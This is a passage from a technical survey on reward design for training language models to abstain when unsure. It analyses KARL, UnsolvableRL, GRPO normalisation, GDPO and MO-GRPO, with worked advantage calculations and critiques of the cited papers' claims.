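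A designer can also build the abstention threshold into a confidence reward. Tan and colleagues show how to shift a safe reward so that honest attempts lose value below a chosen probability and gain value above it. This shift uses the same incentive that caused the collapse, but limits it to answers the designer does not want. Tan and colleagues did not test such a reward, and the total failures on DeepMath suggest that a model may also give up on questions above the threshold.

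Stated confidence does not show whether a task is solvable. An honest model should give a probability of zero to any answer to an unsolvable task, since no answer can be correct, and a probability near zero to its answer to a solvable task far beyond its ability. A user who sees only a low number cannot tell whether to repair the question or try a stronger model. Tan and colleagues raise a version of this problem. When information is missing, a model could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or speculate with a confidence near zero and mention what is missing. To reward the first reply, the designer again needs to know which tasks are unsolvable.

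## Making the reward depend on difficulty

A fixed reward for abstaining stays the same even though the model's chance of being right differs between questions and changes as the model learns. Some newer rewards therefore depend on how often the model currently succeeds at each task. This is also meant to keep the model from learning to abstain on everything before it finds out what it can answer, which can happen when the reward for abstaining is fixed.

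### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions with TruthRL's ternary (three-valued) reward. At batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, accuracy dropped sharply early in training while abstentions rose. At 64, the model soon abstained on every question, which left it no learning signal. They call this the abstention trap.

They looked for the cause in the mix of responses in each group. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they sampled eight responses to each question from NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They excluded groups from which a model could learn nothing about abstaining, either because all the responses were of one kind or because the group had only correct and wrong answers. Most of the remaining groups contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer.

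In such a group, the size of the reward for abstaining does not affect the advantages. If two wrong answers earn −1 each and two abstentions earn *a* each, the mean is (*a* − 1)/2 and the standard deviation is (*a* + 1)/2. For any *a* above −1, the advantage is therefore +1 for each abstention and −1 for each wrong answer (own calculation).

| Reward for abstaining | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
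|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | +1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −0.95 | 0.05 | +1 | −1 |

Lowering the reward therefore doesn't weaken the push towards abstention in these groups. It would if the algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, because the advantages would then shrink from ±0.5 to ±0.05 (own calculation).

The reward for abstaining still matters in groups that contain a correct answer. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is 0.90 when the reward for abstaining is 0, 0.28 when it is −0.5 and −0.25 when it is −0.9 (own calculation). This may be why Jha and colleagues could remove abstentions from multiple-choice answers by lowering this reward. With four options, even random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 90% of groups of eight (own calculation). On open-ended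 questions that the model usually gets wrong, far fewer groups contain a correct answer.

When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining is the best available response, so such a group is not in itself a sign of bad training. The update does harm if it also makes the model abstain on questions it could answer, through the kind of coupling between tasks that Bottman and Oblomkov describe. Groups with both correct answers and abstentions counteract this, but there are too few of them early in training.

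Collapse is also not inevitable. The ternary model in Gao and colleagues' main results abstained on 53.6% of NaturalQuestions, and Wei and colleagues' main models did not collapse either.

### A reward that switches with the group

KARL's reward depends on whether any response in the group is correct.

| Response | At least one correct answer in the group | No correct answer in the group |
|---|---|---|
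| Correct answer | +1 | cannot occur |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

Gao and colleagues call a question "solvable" if the group contains a correct answer. Since the questions they train on come with reference answers, the label describes the model's ability, not whether an answer exists. On an unsolvable task, no answer could be correct, so the rule would always reward "I don't know", but that response does not distinguish a flawed question from a hard one.

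KARL uses the responses that GRPO already samples to judge whether a question is within the model's knowledge, so it needs no extra sampling. This judgement changes as the model learns, unlike TruthRL's fixed "out of knowledge" labels.

#### The group size sets the threshold

The payoffs in the table don't show how cautious the model should be, because the chance of finding a correct answer depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the other *G* − 1 responses all attempt an answer, and each is right with probability *p*, the pass rate. An abstention earns +1 if they all fail and −1 otherwise. An attempt earns +1 with probability *p* and −1 otherwise. Abstaining has the higher average reward when

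$$(1-p)^{G-1} > p.$$

The table gives the pass rate at which the two sides are equal. It also shows how often a task would count as within the model's ability if all *G* responses were attempts (own calculation).

| Group size | Abstaining pays more below | Pass rate 2% | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 8% | 34% | 76% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 15% | 57% | 94% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 28% | 81% | over 99% |

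Developers usually choose the group size by weighing the computation required against the quality of the estimates. Under KARL, group size also sets the accuracy above which a model should attempt a question. With the group size of eight that Gao and colleagues used, a model should attempt any question it would get right more than about one time in five, compared with one in two under TruthRL.

The judgement is also noisy. With a group of eight, a task that the model fails nine times in ten counts as within its ability 57% of the time, so abstaining on it earns −1 in some groups and +1 in others. Gao and colleagues went through their 19,200 training questions only once, so no question had a second group to correct a misleading first one. The errors can still average out across similar questions.

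Group sizes of 4, 8 and 16 gave the following results on NaturalQuestions.

| Group size | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.7 | 40.6 |
| 16 | 41.8 | 42.2 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the poor result for groups of four to questions that the model could answer but didn't answer correctly in any of the four samples. The higher threshold also predicts more abstention. But it predicts less abstention for groups of 16 than for groups of 8, which didn't happen, so the calculation describes the incentive better than it predicts the trained model's behavior.

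One reason may be that KARL's threshold rises as abstention spreads during training, because each abstention in the group leaves one fewer attempt that might succeed. If only three of the other responses are attempts, abstaining has the higher expected reward below a pass rate of 0.32. If only one is, the threshold is 0.50. If all the others abstain, abstaining always earns +1, which an attempt can at best equal (own calculation).

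### Exploring first and abstaining later

In a group without a correct answer, KARL's reward gives the same advantages as TruthRL's. In a group with at least one correct answer, it gives the same advantages as a reward for correct answers alone (own calculation). The switch therefore does not help with the groups that cause the abstention trap, and Gao and colleagues add a training schedule to deal with them.

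In the first stage, a randomly chosen share α of the questions uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the rest use KARL's reward. Under the simpler reward, wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0, so a group of responses containing only those two has no effect on training. The questions that use KARL's reward keep the model abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, every question uses KARL's reward. By default, α is 50% and each stage takes half of the training steps.

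Gao and colleagues varied α with the Llama model. These are percentages on NaturalQuestions.

| Share with the simple reward in stage one | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 42.4 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| 75% | 39.3 | 13.7 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 55.5 | 44.5 | 0.0 |

With a share of 0%, KARL's reward applies from the start, and the results are close to the ternary reward's (34.9% correct and 53.6% abstained). Most of KARL's improvement on this test therefore comes from the schedule. With a share of 100%, abstentions disappear in the first stage and do not return, because the second stage has none to reinforce.

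Between these extremes, abstentions rose from 35.5% to 47.0% as the share of the simple reward increased from 25% to 75%, even though more of the simple reward should mean fewer abstentions. Chance differences between training runs may explain this. If so, the experiment supports mixing the two rewards but not a share of exactly 50%.

The length of the first stage had a more regular effect. As its share of training rose from none to all, correct answers rose from 36.0% to 50.6% and wrong answers from 14.0% to 31.4%. Gao and colleagues say that the second stage turns wrong answers into abstentions without reducing accuracy. This is true relative to the untrained model, which answered 38.7% correctly. But the full method abstained 22.6 percentage points more often than the run that stayed in the first stage, and about 35% of those extra withheld answers would have been right if the two models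 could otherwise answer the same questions correctly (own calculation).

The training questions must also be hard enough. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the final model abstained on 0.5% of questions and got 51.0% wrong. On such easy questions, at least one answer in a group of eight is almost always correct, so the model is almost never rewarded for abstaining. Training on questions with a pass rate of about 10% gave nearly the same results as the standard mixture.

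#### KARL against the ternary reward

Gao and colleagues trained both models to give short answers without writing out their reasoning, and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to check whether the answers were correct. The percentages are again for NaturalQuestions.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| | Correct answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
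| | Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| | Correct answers only | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| | Ternary reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| | KARL | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

KARL gave more correct answers than the ternary reward and also more wrong ones. To rank the methods, Gao and colleagues use a score called Rely. If *T*, *F* and *U* are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, it is

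$$(1-U)(1-F)+UT.$$

KARL beats the ternary reward on Rely by 66.8 to 59.8 with Llama and by 51.3 to 26.0 with Qwen. However, Rely penalizes abstention heavily, giving a model that abstains on everything the same score of 0 as one that answers everything wrongly (own calculation). When scored by accuracy minus errors, KARL still leads with Llama, 26.0 to 23.4, but trails with Qwen, 2.1 to 6.8 (own calculation).

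The additional answers that KARL gave allow a better comparison. A model with a threshold of 0.20 should answer some questions that a model with a threshold of 0.50 would not, and those extra answers should be right between 20% and 50% of the time. The table shows how often they were right (own calculation from the difference in correct and wrong answers between the two methods). BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

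| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 60% | 43% |
| TriviaQA | 74% | 59% |
| BioASQ | 77% | 55% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90% | 61% |

In seven of the eight cases, more than half of the extra answers were right. The ternary models therefore seem to have abstained on many questions where answering would have earned more reward on average, as one would expect if early training had made them abstain too often. This is better evidence for the trap than the Rely score, which would be higher for a less cautious model anyway.

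Two things weaken it. KARL's first stage may have improved the model's recall, so some of the extra answers may reflect new knowledge. The tests also used the model's most likely response, which can be right more often than the random samples that set the thresholds.

In Gao and colleagues' results, KARL has the highest Rely score for every model and test set except Qwen on ARC-Challenge, where the ternary reward scored 91.1 and KARL 89.4. They nevertheless state that KARL scored highest in every case.

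### UnsolvableRL's difficulty term

KARL treats one correct answer in eight the same as seven. UnsolvableRL's reward for abstaining changes gradually instead. Peng and colleagues define it as

$$r_{\text{abstain}}=\lambda(\tau-\beta),$$

where β is the share of the group's responses that are correct, counting correct reports that a task is unsolvable. The target accuracy τ is the value of β at which abstaining earns nothing. Below it abstaining earns a positive reward, and above it a negative one. The constant λ sets the size of the reward.

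A lucky guess changes the reward for abstaining less in UnsolvableRL than in KARL. In KARL, the first correct answer lowers that reward by 2. In UnsolvableRL, which uses groups of twelve responses, each additional correct answer lowers it by λ/12. With τ = 0.4, it turns negative only when at least five responses are correct. If one response abstains and the other eleven attempt a task with a 10% pass rate, that happens about 0.3% of the time (own calculation).

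If all the other responses are attempts, β is close to the pass rate *p*. An attempt earns *p* on average, so abstaining pays more when λ(τ − *p*) > *p*. Rearranging gives

$$p<\frac{\lambda\tau}{1+\lambda}.$$

Peng and colleagues raise τ linearly from 0.4 to 1.0 over 400 training steps so that the model explores early and is more careful once it has improved. The next table shows the pass rate below which abstaining gives more reward than answering at each end of this schedule (own calculation).

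| λ | τ = 0.4 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The paper gives no value for λ, although λ affects the threshold about as much as τ does. Anyone reproducing the method from the paper would have to guess whether the final model should answer questions it gets right at least 20% of the time or only those it gets right at least 67% of the time.

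#### Abstentions raise the reward for abstaining

The program counts an abstention as an incorrect response when it calculates β. More abstentions therefore lower β, and a lower β raises the reward for abstaining. An example is a group of twelve in which half of the attempts are correct, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.7 (own calculation).

| Abstentions | Correct answers | β | Reward for abstaining | Average reward for an attempt |
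|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The model is equally good at the task in all three rows, but attempting it gives a higher reward when the group has two or six abstentions, while abstaining does when it has ten. As the share of abstentions in the group grows, the threshold rises from λτ/(1 + λ) towards λτ. At the end of the schedule with λ = 1, abstaining when the rest of the group abstains would give at least as much reward as attempting any task, even one that the model always gets right (own calculation).

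A designer could avoid this by calculating β from the attempts alone, which would keep β at 0.5 in every row and the reward for abstaining at 0.2. However, the estimate in the last row would then come from only two attempts. Averaging over earlier groups for the same task would help, since each training task comes up about nine times in the 4-billion-parameter model's 400 steps of 14 tasks each (own calculation), but the average would lag behind the model's progress.

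UnsolvableRL is also vulnerable to the ordinary abstention trap. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, wrong answers earn 0 and abstentions earn λτ, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels both λ and τ. The models probably avoided the trap because they rarely abstained at first, which made such groups rare.

#### Does the target have to rise?

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed τ would eventually make abstention impossible, because β rises above τ as the model improves and the reward for abstaining becomes negative. Answering never earns less than 0 on average, so the model would then have no reason to abstain, even on a task where its chance of success was 1%.

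This is correct if β measures accuracy over a whole batch of tasks. With a batch accuracy of 0.7 and τ = 0.4, abstaining earns −0.3λ on every task, easy or hard. But although Peng and colleagues refer to "batch accuracy" in their argument, they define β as the accuracy of the current group, which contains responses to only one task. On a task that the model solves once in twelve attempts, β is 0.08 however well it does on other tasks, and abstaining still earns 0.32λ (own calculation).

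When accuracy is measured per task, a fixed τ keeps the threshold constant. If λ = 1 and τ = 0.4, abstaining always earns more reward than answering on tasks with a pass rate below 0.2. Raising τ makes the model more cautious over time, which may be desirable, but it isn't needed to keep the model abstaining.

The experiment fits this reading better. The 4-billion-parameter model still abstained 4.36% of the time with τ fixed at 0.4, and 6.87% of the time with the rising target. Its overall score, the mean of solved tasks and correct unsolvability reports, was 78.4 with τ fixed and 78.6 with the rising target. If the abstention rates and scores cover the same responses, the rising target reduced other failures from about 17.2% to 14.5% without lowering the score (own calculation). That would be a useful gain, although it rests on one training run for each setting.

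Peng and colleagues chose the starting value of τ after testing different values in runs of only 40 steps each. A value of 0.4 generally gave strong accuracy, and lower values made little difference. The groups contained so few abstentions that 40 steps could hardly have shown how τ affects abstention.

#### Abstention did not follow difficulty

The first version of the paper breaks abstentions down by task. Each cell below gives, in percent, the abstention rate before and after training and the share of solvable tasks solved after training.

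| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 92.0 | 0.0 / 0.3 / 79.0 |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 24.7 / 26.8 / 41.1 | 9.4 / 23.4 / 21.9 |
| Hamiltonian path | 12.0 / 19.0 / 55.0 | 9.3 / 18.0 / 17.0 |
| Hitori | 4.0 / 2.3 / 63.5 | 0.5 / 1.8 / 6.0 |
| Maze | 0.0 / 0.0 / 96.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 8.6 |
| AIME mathematics | 0.0 / 0.0 / 69.2 | 0.2 / 1.9 / 37.3 |

If the difficulty term worked as intended, the models would abstain most on the tasks they solve least. Qwen3-4B roughly fits this pattern on the network puzzles, but it never abstained on AIME problems, even though it failed about 31% of the solvable ones. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 6.0% of the solvable Hitori puzzles but abstained on just 1.8% of them, and it solved only 8.6% of the solvable mazes but never abstained on them.

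The abstention rates after training follow the rates before it much more closely. Both models abstained mainly on the two network puzzles, where they had already abstained before training. On mazes, neither model had ever abstained, so the reward had no abstentions to reinforce, whatever λ and τ were. For these tasks, the designer would first have to give the model examples of abstention, as Jha and colleagues did on mathematics.

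#### The comparison with TruthRL

Peng and colleagues also compare their method with TruthRL, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They report a score of 45.5 and an abstention rate of 10.58% for "our method", but in the results table those figures belong to a version trained without unsolvable tasks and without the penalty for false unsolvability reports. The final model scored 50.9 and abstained 9.52% of the time. The comparison therefore tests a reduced version of UnsolvableRL, so it provides evidence about the abstention reward but not about the complete method.

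In theory, the two abstention rewards need not differ much by the end of training. If λ = 1, UnsolvableRL's threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which is TruthRL's threshold throughout (own calculation). The main difference would then be that UnsolvableRL reaches the same level of caution more gradually.

### Paying more for correct answers to hard tasks

The reward for a correct answer can also depend on difficulty. A designer may want to give a larger reward for solving hard tasks, so that the model doesn't spend its training improving on tasks it can nearly always do.

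GRPO already gives correct answers more weight on harder tasks to some extent. If a share *p* of the answers in a group is correct and the rest are wrong, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. In a group of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if one is correct, 1.00 if four are and 0.38 if seven are. The group as a whole still has the most influence when half of its answers are correct, because a single correct answer is strongly reinforced but is only one of eight (own calculation).

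Multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a difficulty bonus has no effect in such a group, because GRPO's advantage formula cancels the rescaling. When the reward also covers abstention, the bonus does change the advantages, but probably not in the way the designer wants. The table shows a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers under a ternary reward, with and without doubling the reward for the correct answer (own calculation).

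| Reward for a correct answer | Advantage, correct | Advantage, abstention | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.33 | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| +2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The bonus barely increases the encouragement to answer correctly, and it nearly halves the encouragement to abstain. Under Chow's rule, with 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2 also lowers the confidence needed to answer from one half to one third. A bonus for hard tasks therefore encourages guessing on the tasks where abstention is most useful.

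The algorithm can avoid this by calculating the group's advantages first and then multiplying them all by the same weight. A weight of 2 would double the effect of a hard task without changing which responses it favours. It would also double the effect of any mistake in judging the responses, and a single mistake matters a great deal when only one answer in the group is correct.

Neither method helps when every response is a wrong answer, because no response earns the bonus and the advantages that the weight multiplies are all zero.

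### Abstaining on a task or learning to solve it

KARL rewards abstention on tasks that the model always fails, which are also the tasks from which it has the most left to learn. This reward makes later success less likely, because the model can only discover a solution by attempting the task. With a pass rate of 2%, eight attempts have a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If the model abstains in six of the eight responses, the chance falls to 4% (own calculation).

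*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) describes NuRL, a method for learning from these tasks. The paper calls them "unsolvable" to the model, although they have correct answers and are only beyond the model's ability. Before reinforcement learning, the model receives each question with its answer, writes an explanation and condenses it into a hint containing the core knowledge needed. During training, the model first attempts each question without help. If every attempt fails, NuRL adds the hint and samples a new group of attempts. Some of these may succeed, which provides a learning signal that would otherwise be missing.

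NuRL improved on ordinary GRPO across six benchmarks and three models. It also raised the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts, while ordinary GRPO left that share unchanged. This suggests that hints can extend the range of problems a model can solve, whereas GRPO mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Abstract hints worked best. Revealing the answer made performance worse, probably because a model can copy an answer without learning how to find it. Hints also worked best when used only where needed and after ordinary GRPO had stopped improving performance.

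That last result fits KARL's schedule, in which the model explores before it learns to abstain. A designer could combine the two by training first for correct answers, then adding hints on the tasks that still fail, and only then rewarding abstention. The model would still have to abstain sometimes during the earlier stages, since KARL's model never resumed abstaining after a first stage that rewarded only correct answers.

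The program would also need to estimate difficulty from the attempts without a hint. Suppose the model solves a task in six of eight attempts with a hint but never without one. KARL's rule, applied to the hinted group, would penalise abstaining on that task. But users will not supply the hint, so abstaining is still the honest response until the model can solve the task unaided.

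## Adding the components together

The algorithm combines the component rewards into one number per response, then compares that number with those of the other responses in the group. This comparison can cancel a large component reward or greatly amplify a small one, so the component rewards alone do not determine how strongly training reinforces each kind of response.

### From rewards to advantages

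Peng and colleagues add UnsolvableRL's accuracy, detection and difficulty terms:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{detect}} + R_{\text{cal}}.$$

Each response triggers only one of these terms and the other two are 0, so the total reward equals that term. Abstain-R1 instead adds rewards for the same response, so a well-formed correct answer earns 1 for its format and 1 for its content.

Suppose a model writes four responses to a solvable task, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.4. One is correct, one is wrong, one falsely reports the task as unsolvable and one abstains. A quarter of the responses are correct, so β is 0.25 and the reward for abstaining is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The mean reward is 0.1625 and the standard deviation is 0.540 (own calculation).

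| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0.8375 | 1.55 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −0.1625 | −0.30 |
| False report | −0.5 | −0.6625 | −1.23 |
| Abstention | 0.15 | −0.0125 | −0.02 |

The algorithm applies each advantage to every word of the response, including the reasoning. The abstention's reward is positive but just below the group's mean, so its advantage is slightly negative and the update has little effect on it.

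The next table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row (own calculation).

| Change | Correct | Wrong | False report | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | −0.30 | −1.23 | −0.02 |
| λ = 2 | 1.47 | −0.37 | −1.29 | 0.18 |
| ρ = −1 | 1.36 | −0.05 | −1.46 | 0.16 |
| A second wrong answer replaces the false report | 1.71 | −0.69 | – | −0.33 |
| The same replacement, with λ = 2 | 1.65 | −0.80 | – | −0.06 |

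Doubling λ makes the abstention's advantage positive, as a designer would expect. Doubling the false-unsolvable penalty ρ has almost the same effect, even though ρ is not part of the abstention's reward, because the heavier penalty lowers the group's mean reward below the abstention's.

When a wrong answer replaces the false report, the mean rises and the update discourages abstention even with λ = 2. Abstention has a positive advantage only if λ exceeds 1.11 in the original group and 2.22 in the group without a false report (own calculation). A λ that encourages abstention early in training could therefore discourage it later because the model has stopped making false reports.

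### Easy and hard tasks

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each task contributes to training. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the rewards on a task with pass rate *p* have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is small when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages on very easy and very hard tasks.

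*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that, for large groups, training pushes on a task in proportion to $p(1-p)$ without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. A task with a 50% pass rate therefore gets about 25 times the push of a task with a 1% pass rate without the division, but only about 5 times with it (own calculation). This means GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the tasks instead of the average pass rate.

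*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division:

$$A_i = r_i - \mu.$$

The paper also identifies a bias in GRPO that may make wrong responses progressively longer. GRPO averages each response's contribution over its length, so a long wrong response receives a smaller penalty per word than a short one.

Dropping the division keeps the advantages within a group in the same proportions but changes their size relative to other groups. The four responses above would have advantages of 0.84, −0.16, −0.66 and −0.01. If the same task produced three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention would receive a reward of 0.4. GRPO would give it an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the correct answer received in the first group. Dr. GRPO would give it 0.30, about a third of the correct answer's 0.84 (own calculation).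 The division therefore gives more weight to the groups that drive the abstention trap.

Some distortion that depends on difficulty remains even without the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that comparing answers with the group's mean undervalues correct answers to hard tasks and overvalues those to sufficiently easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without correcting it. For example, a correct answer to a task with a 10% pass rate should have an advantage of 3, but GRPO gives it at most 2.65 in a group of eight (own calculation).

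### Different rewards, same advantage

Summing the components first also discards information about which ones a response satisfied. Under Abstain-R1's formula, a badly formatted correct answer would earn 1 if the program could still find it, the same as a well-formatted wrong answer.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a related loss of information. They consider two responses scored on two components, each worth 0 or 1. Whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, GRPO gives the worse response an advantage of −1 and the better one +1. (Their figures are ±0.71 because they define the standard deviation slightly differently.) They argue that a response satisfying both components should get a larger advantage than one satisfying only one.

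Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each component within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is component *k* of response *i*'s reward, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that component's mean and standard deviation in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. With equal weights, the better response now has an advantage of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A final step normalises the sums across the whole batch of tasks so adding components doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

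Normalising the components separately cannot recover every lost distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two of three responses satisfy only one component and the third satisfies only the other. They say GDPO would produce nonzero advantages for this group, but the two normalised components cancel exactly, so every advantage is 0 (own calculation).

#### What GDPO changed in practice

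Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external tools such as search functions. One reward component was 0 or 1 for following the required format, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 for choosing the right tool and settings. The percentages are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing | 29.3 | 0.0 |
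| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

GDPO improved both measures by a few points. More strikingly, the model never learned the format when the algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, probably because the format component has a much smaller range. When responses differ only in format, dividing by the small standard deviation of their rewards makes the difference count as much as a large difference in correctness. Without the division, it stays small. Dr. GRPO's correction, which removes this division, could therefore prevent a model from learning one of the weaker components.

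On mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 29.8% of AIME problems before this training, 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO therefore shortened the responses while keeping accuracy on these problems about the same. It did better than GRPO in most of their comparisons, though GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few.

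#### When one component drowns out another

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed the same separate normalisation, with equal weights and no batch step, to keep the component that varies most from dominating the summed reward. If the components vary independently and the group is large, the correlation between component *k* and the advantage is $\sigma_k/\sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the component's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. With two components whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Separate normalisation makes both 0.71 (own calculation from the paper's formulas).

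In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained to translate English into Chinese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. After training with GRPO, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, because the readability score also rewarded text in other languages. The figure was 70.7% with Dr. GRPO and 5.6% with MO-GRPO, compared with 14.7% before this training.

However, a large penalty for output in the wrong language cut GRPO's figure to 1.2% and MO-GRPO's to 0.6%. Fixing the faulty component therefore worked better than rebalancing it. In a test on Japanese, Ichihara and colleagues also scaled the components once, using averages from an existing dataset, and saw no sign of the problem. They conclude that giving the components a reasonable scale matters more than normalising them within every group.

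#### Why separate normalisation can erase the payoffs

The method has a serious drawback when used with a reward for abstention, which neither paper tested. The table shows the method applied, with equal weights, to the group of four responses from UnsolvableRL (own calculation).

| Response | Components summed first | Components normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.55 | 1.73 |
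| Wrong answer | −0.30 | −0.58 |
| False report | −1.23 | −2.89 |
| Abstention | −0.02 | 1.73 |

The abstention earned 0.15 and the correct answer earned 1, but they now have the same advantage. GDPO's batch step would not separate them, because it shifts and scales every response's advantage in the same way. If τ were 0.2, the abstention would earn −0.05 and its advantage would be −1.73. GDPO would thus turn UnsolvableRL's gradual reward into one with only two values, regardless of the size of λ.

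Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling a component does not change how MO-GRPO ranks responses. They present this as an advantage, because a designer often does not know how the scales of two learned reward models compare. But designers choose the scale of the payoffs for abstention and false reports deliberately, and with separate normalisation a false-unsolvable penalty of −0.5 has the same effect as one of −9. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when the objectives differ in importance.

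Weights applied after normalisation could restore the differences. In the group above, weights of 1 for accuracy, 0.5 for detection and 0.15 for difficulty reproduce the original proportions, but a group with a different share of correct answers would require different weights (own calculation).

A simpler solution is to keep the payoffs for answers, abstentions and unsolvability reports in a single component and to normalise only other rewards, such as the one for format, separately. The thresholds in the payoffs depend on the ratios between them, and normalising the payoffs together preserves those ratios.

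Equal weighting can also keep a model from learning when two components conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model with one reward that tended to favour long responses and another for matching a reference length. Under MO-GRPO, the first score fell from 5.55 to 5.51 and the second rose from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider staying close to the original model the best outcome in this case, but training for accuracy and abstention, which also conflict, would have failed if it changed the model so little.

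### Other ways to settle conflicts

A designer can also handle conflicts between components by changing the rule instead of the normalisation.

| Approach | Rule | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional reward | Pay one component only if another reaches a set level | Which component has priority, and the level |
| Stages | Train with one reward, then switch to another | The order, the time of the switch, and which behaviours to keep alive |
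| Changing weights | Raise or lower a weight as training proceeds | A schedule, or a measurement for the weight to follow |
| Error limit | Maximise correct answers while keeping wrong answers below a limit | The limit, and the tasks on which to measure it |

**Conditional rewards.** Liu and colleagues found that their models learned to be brief before learning to be correct, because brevity was easier. Lowering the weight of the length component from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct had a much larger effect. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

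Such a condition would matter even more in a reward that includes abstention, because "I don't know" can be very short. Suppose a designer adds 1 point for brevity to TruthRL's reward. A short abstention then earns 1, the same as a correct answer that needs a long solution, so the model never gains by attempting difficult tasks. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, abstention earns 0 again. But a short correct answer earns 2 instead of 1, which encourages guessing, as a bonus for hard tasks does (own calculation).

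**Stages.** KARL's two stages are the clearest measured case for abstention, and they work only if some abstentions survive the first.

UnsolvableRL's rising target accuracy is an example of changing weights. Overall scores were nearly equal with a rising and a fixed target, but the model trained with the rising target solved more of the solvable tasks (69.4% versus 66.1%) and reported fewer of the unsolvable ones (87.5% versus 90.6%). The two settings thus seem to balance solving and reporting differently, although each result comes from one run.

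In Peng and colleagues' 40-step runs with fixed targets, raising the target τ from 0.4 to 1.0 increased abstentions from 9.2% to 16.3% and lowered the overall score from 61.4 to 58.9. The target therefore affected how often the model abstained even in a short run.

The straight-line schedule for τ comes from the paper's appendix. In the main text, τ instead follows a moving average of the model's confidence on solvable tasks. A straight line is easy to reproduce but doesn't account for how fast the model learns. A moving average adapts to the model's progress, but the designer has to decide how quickly it should react.

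**Error limits.** Instead of choosing a penalty for wrong answers, a designer can choose how many wrong answers to tolerate:

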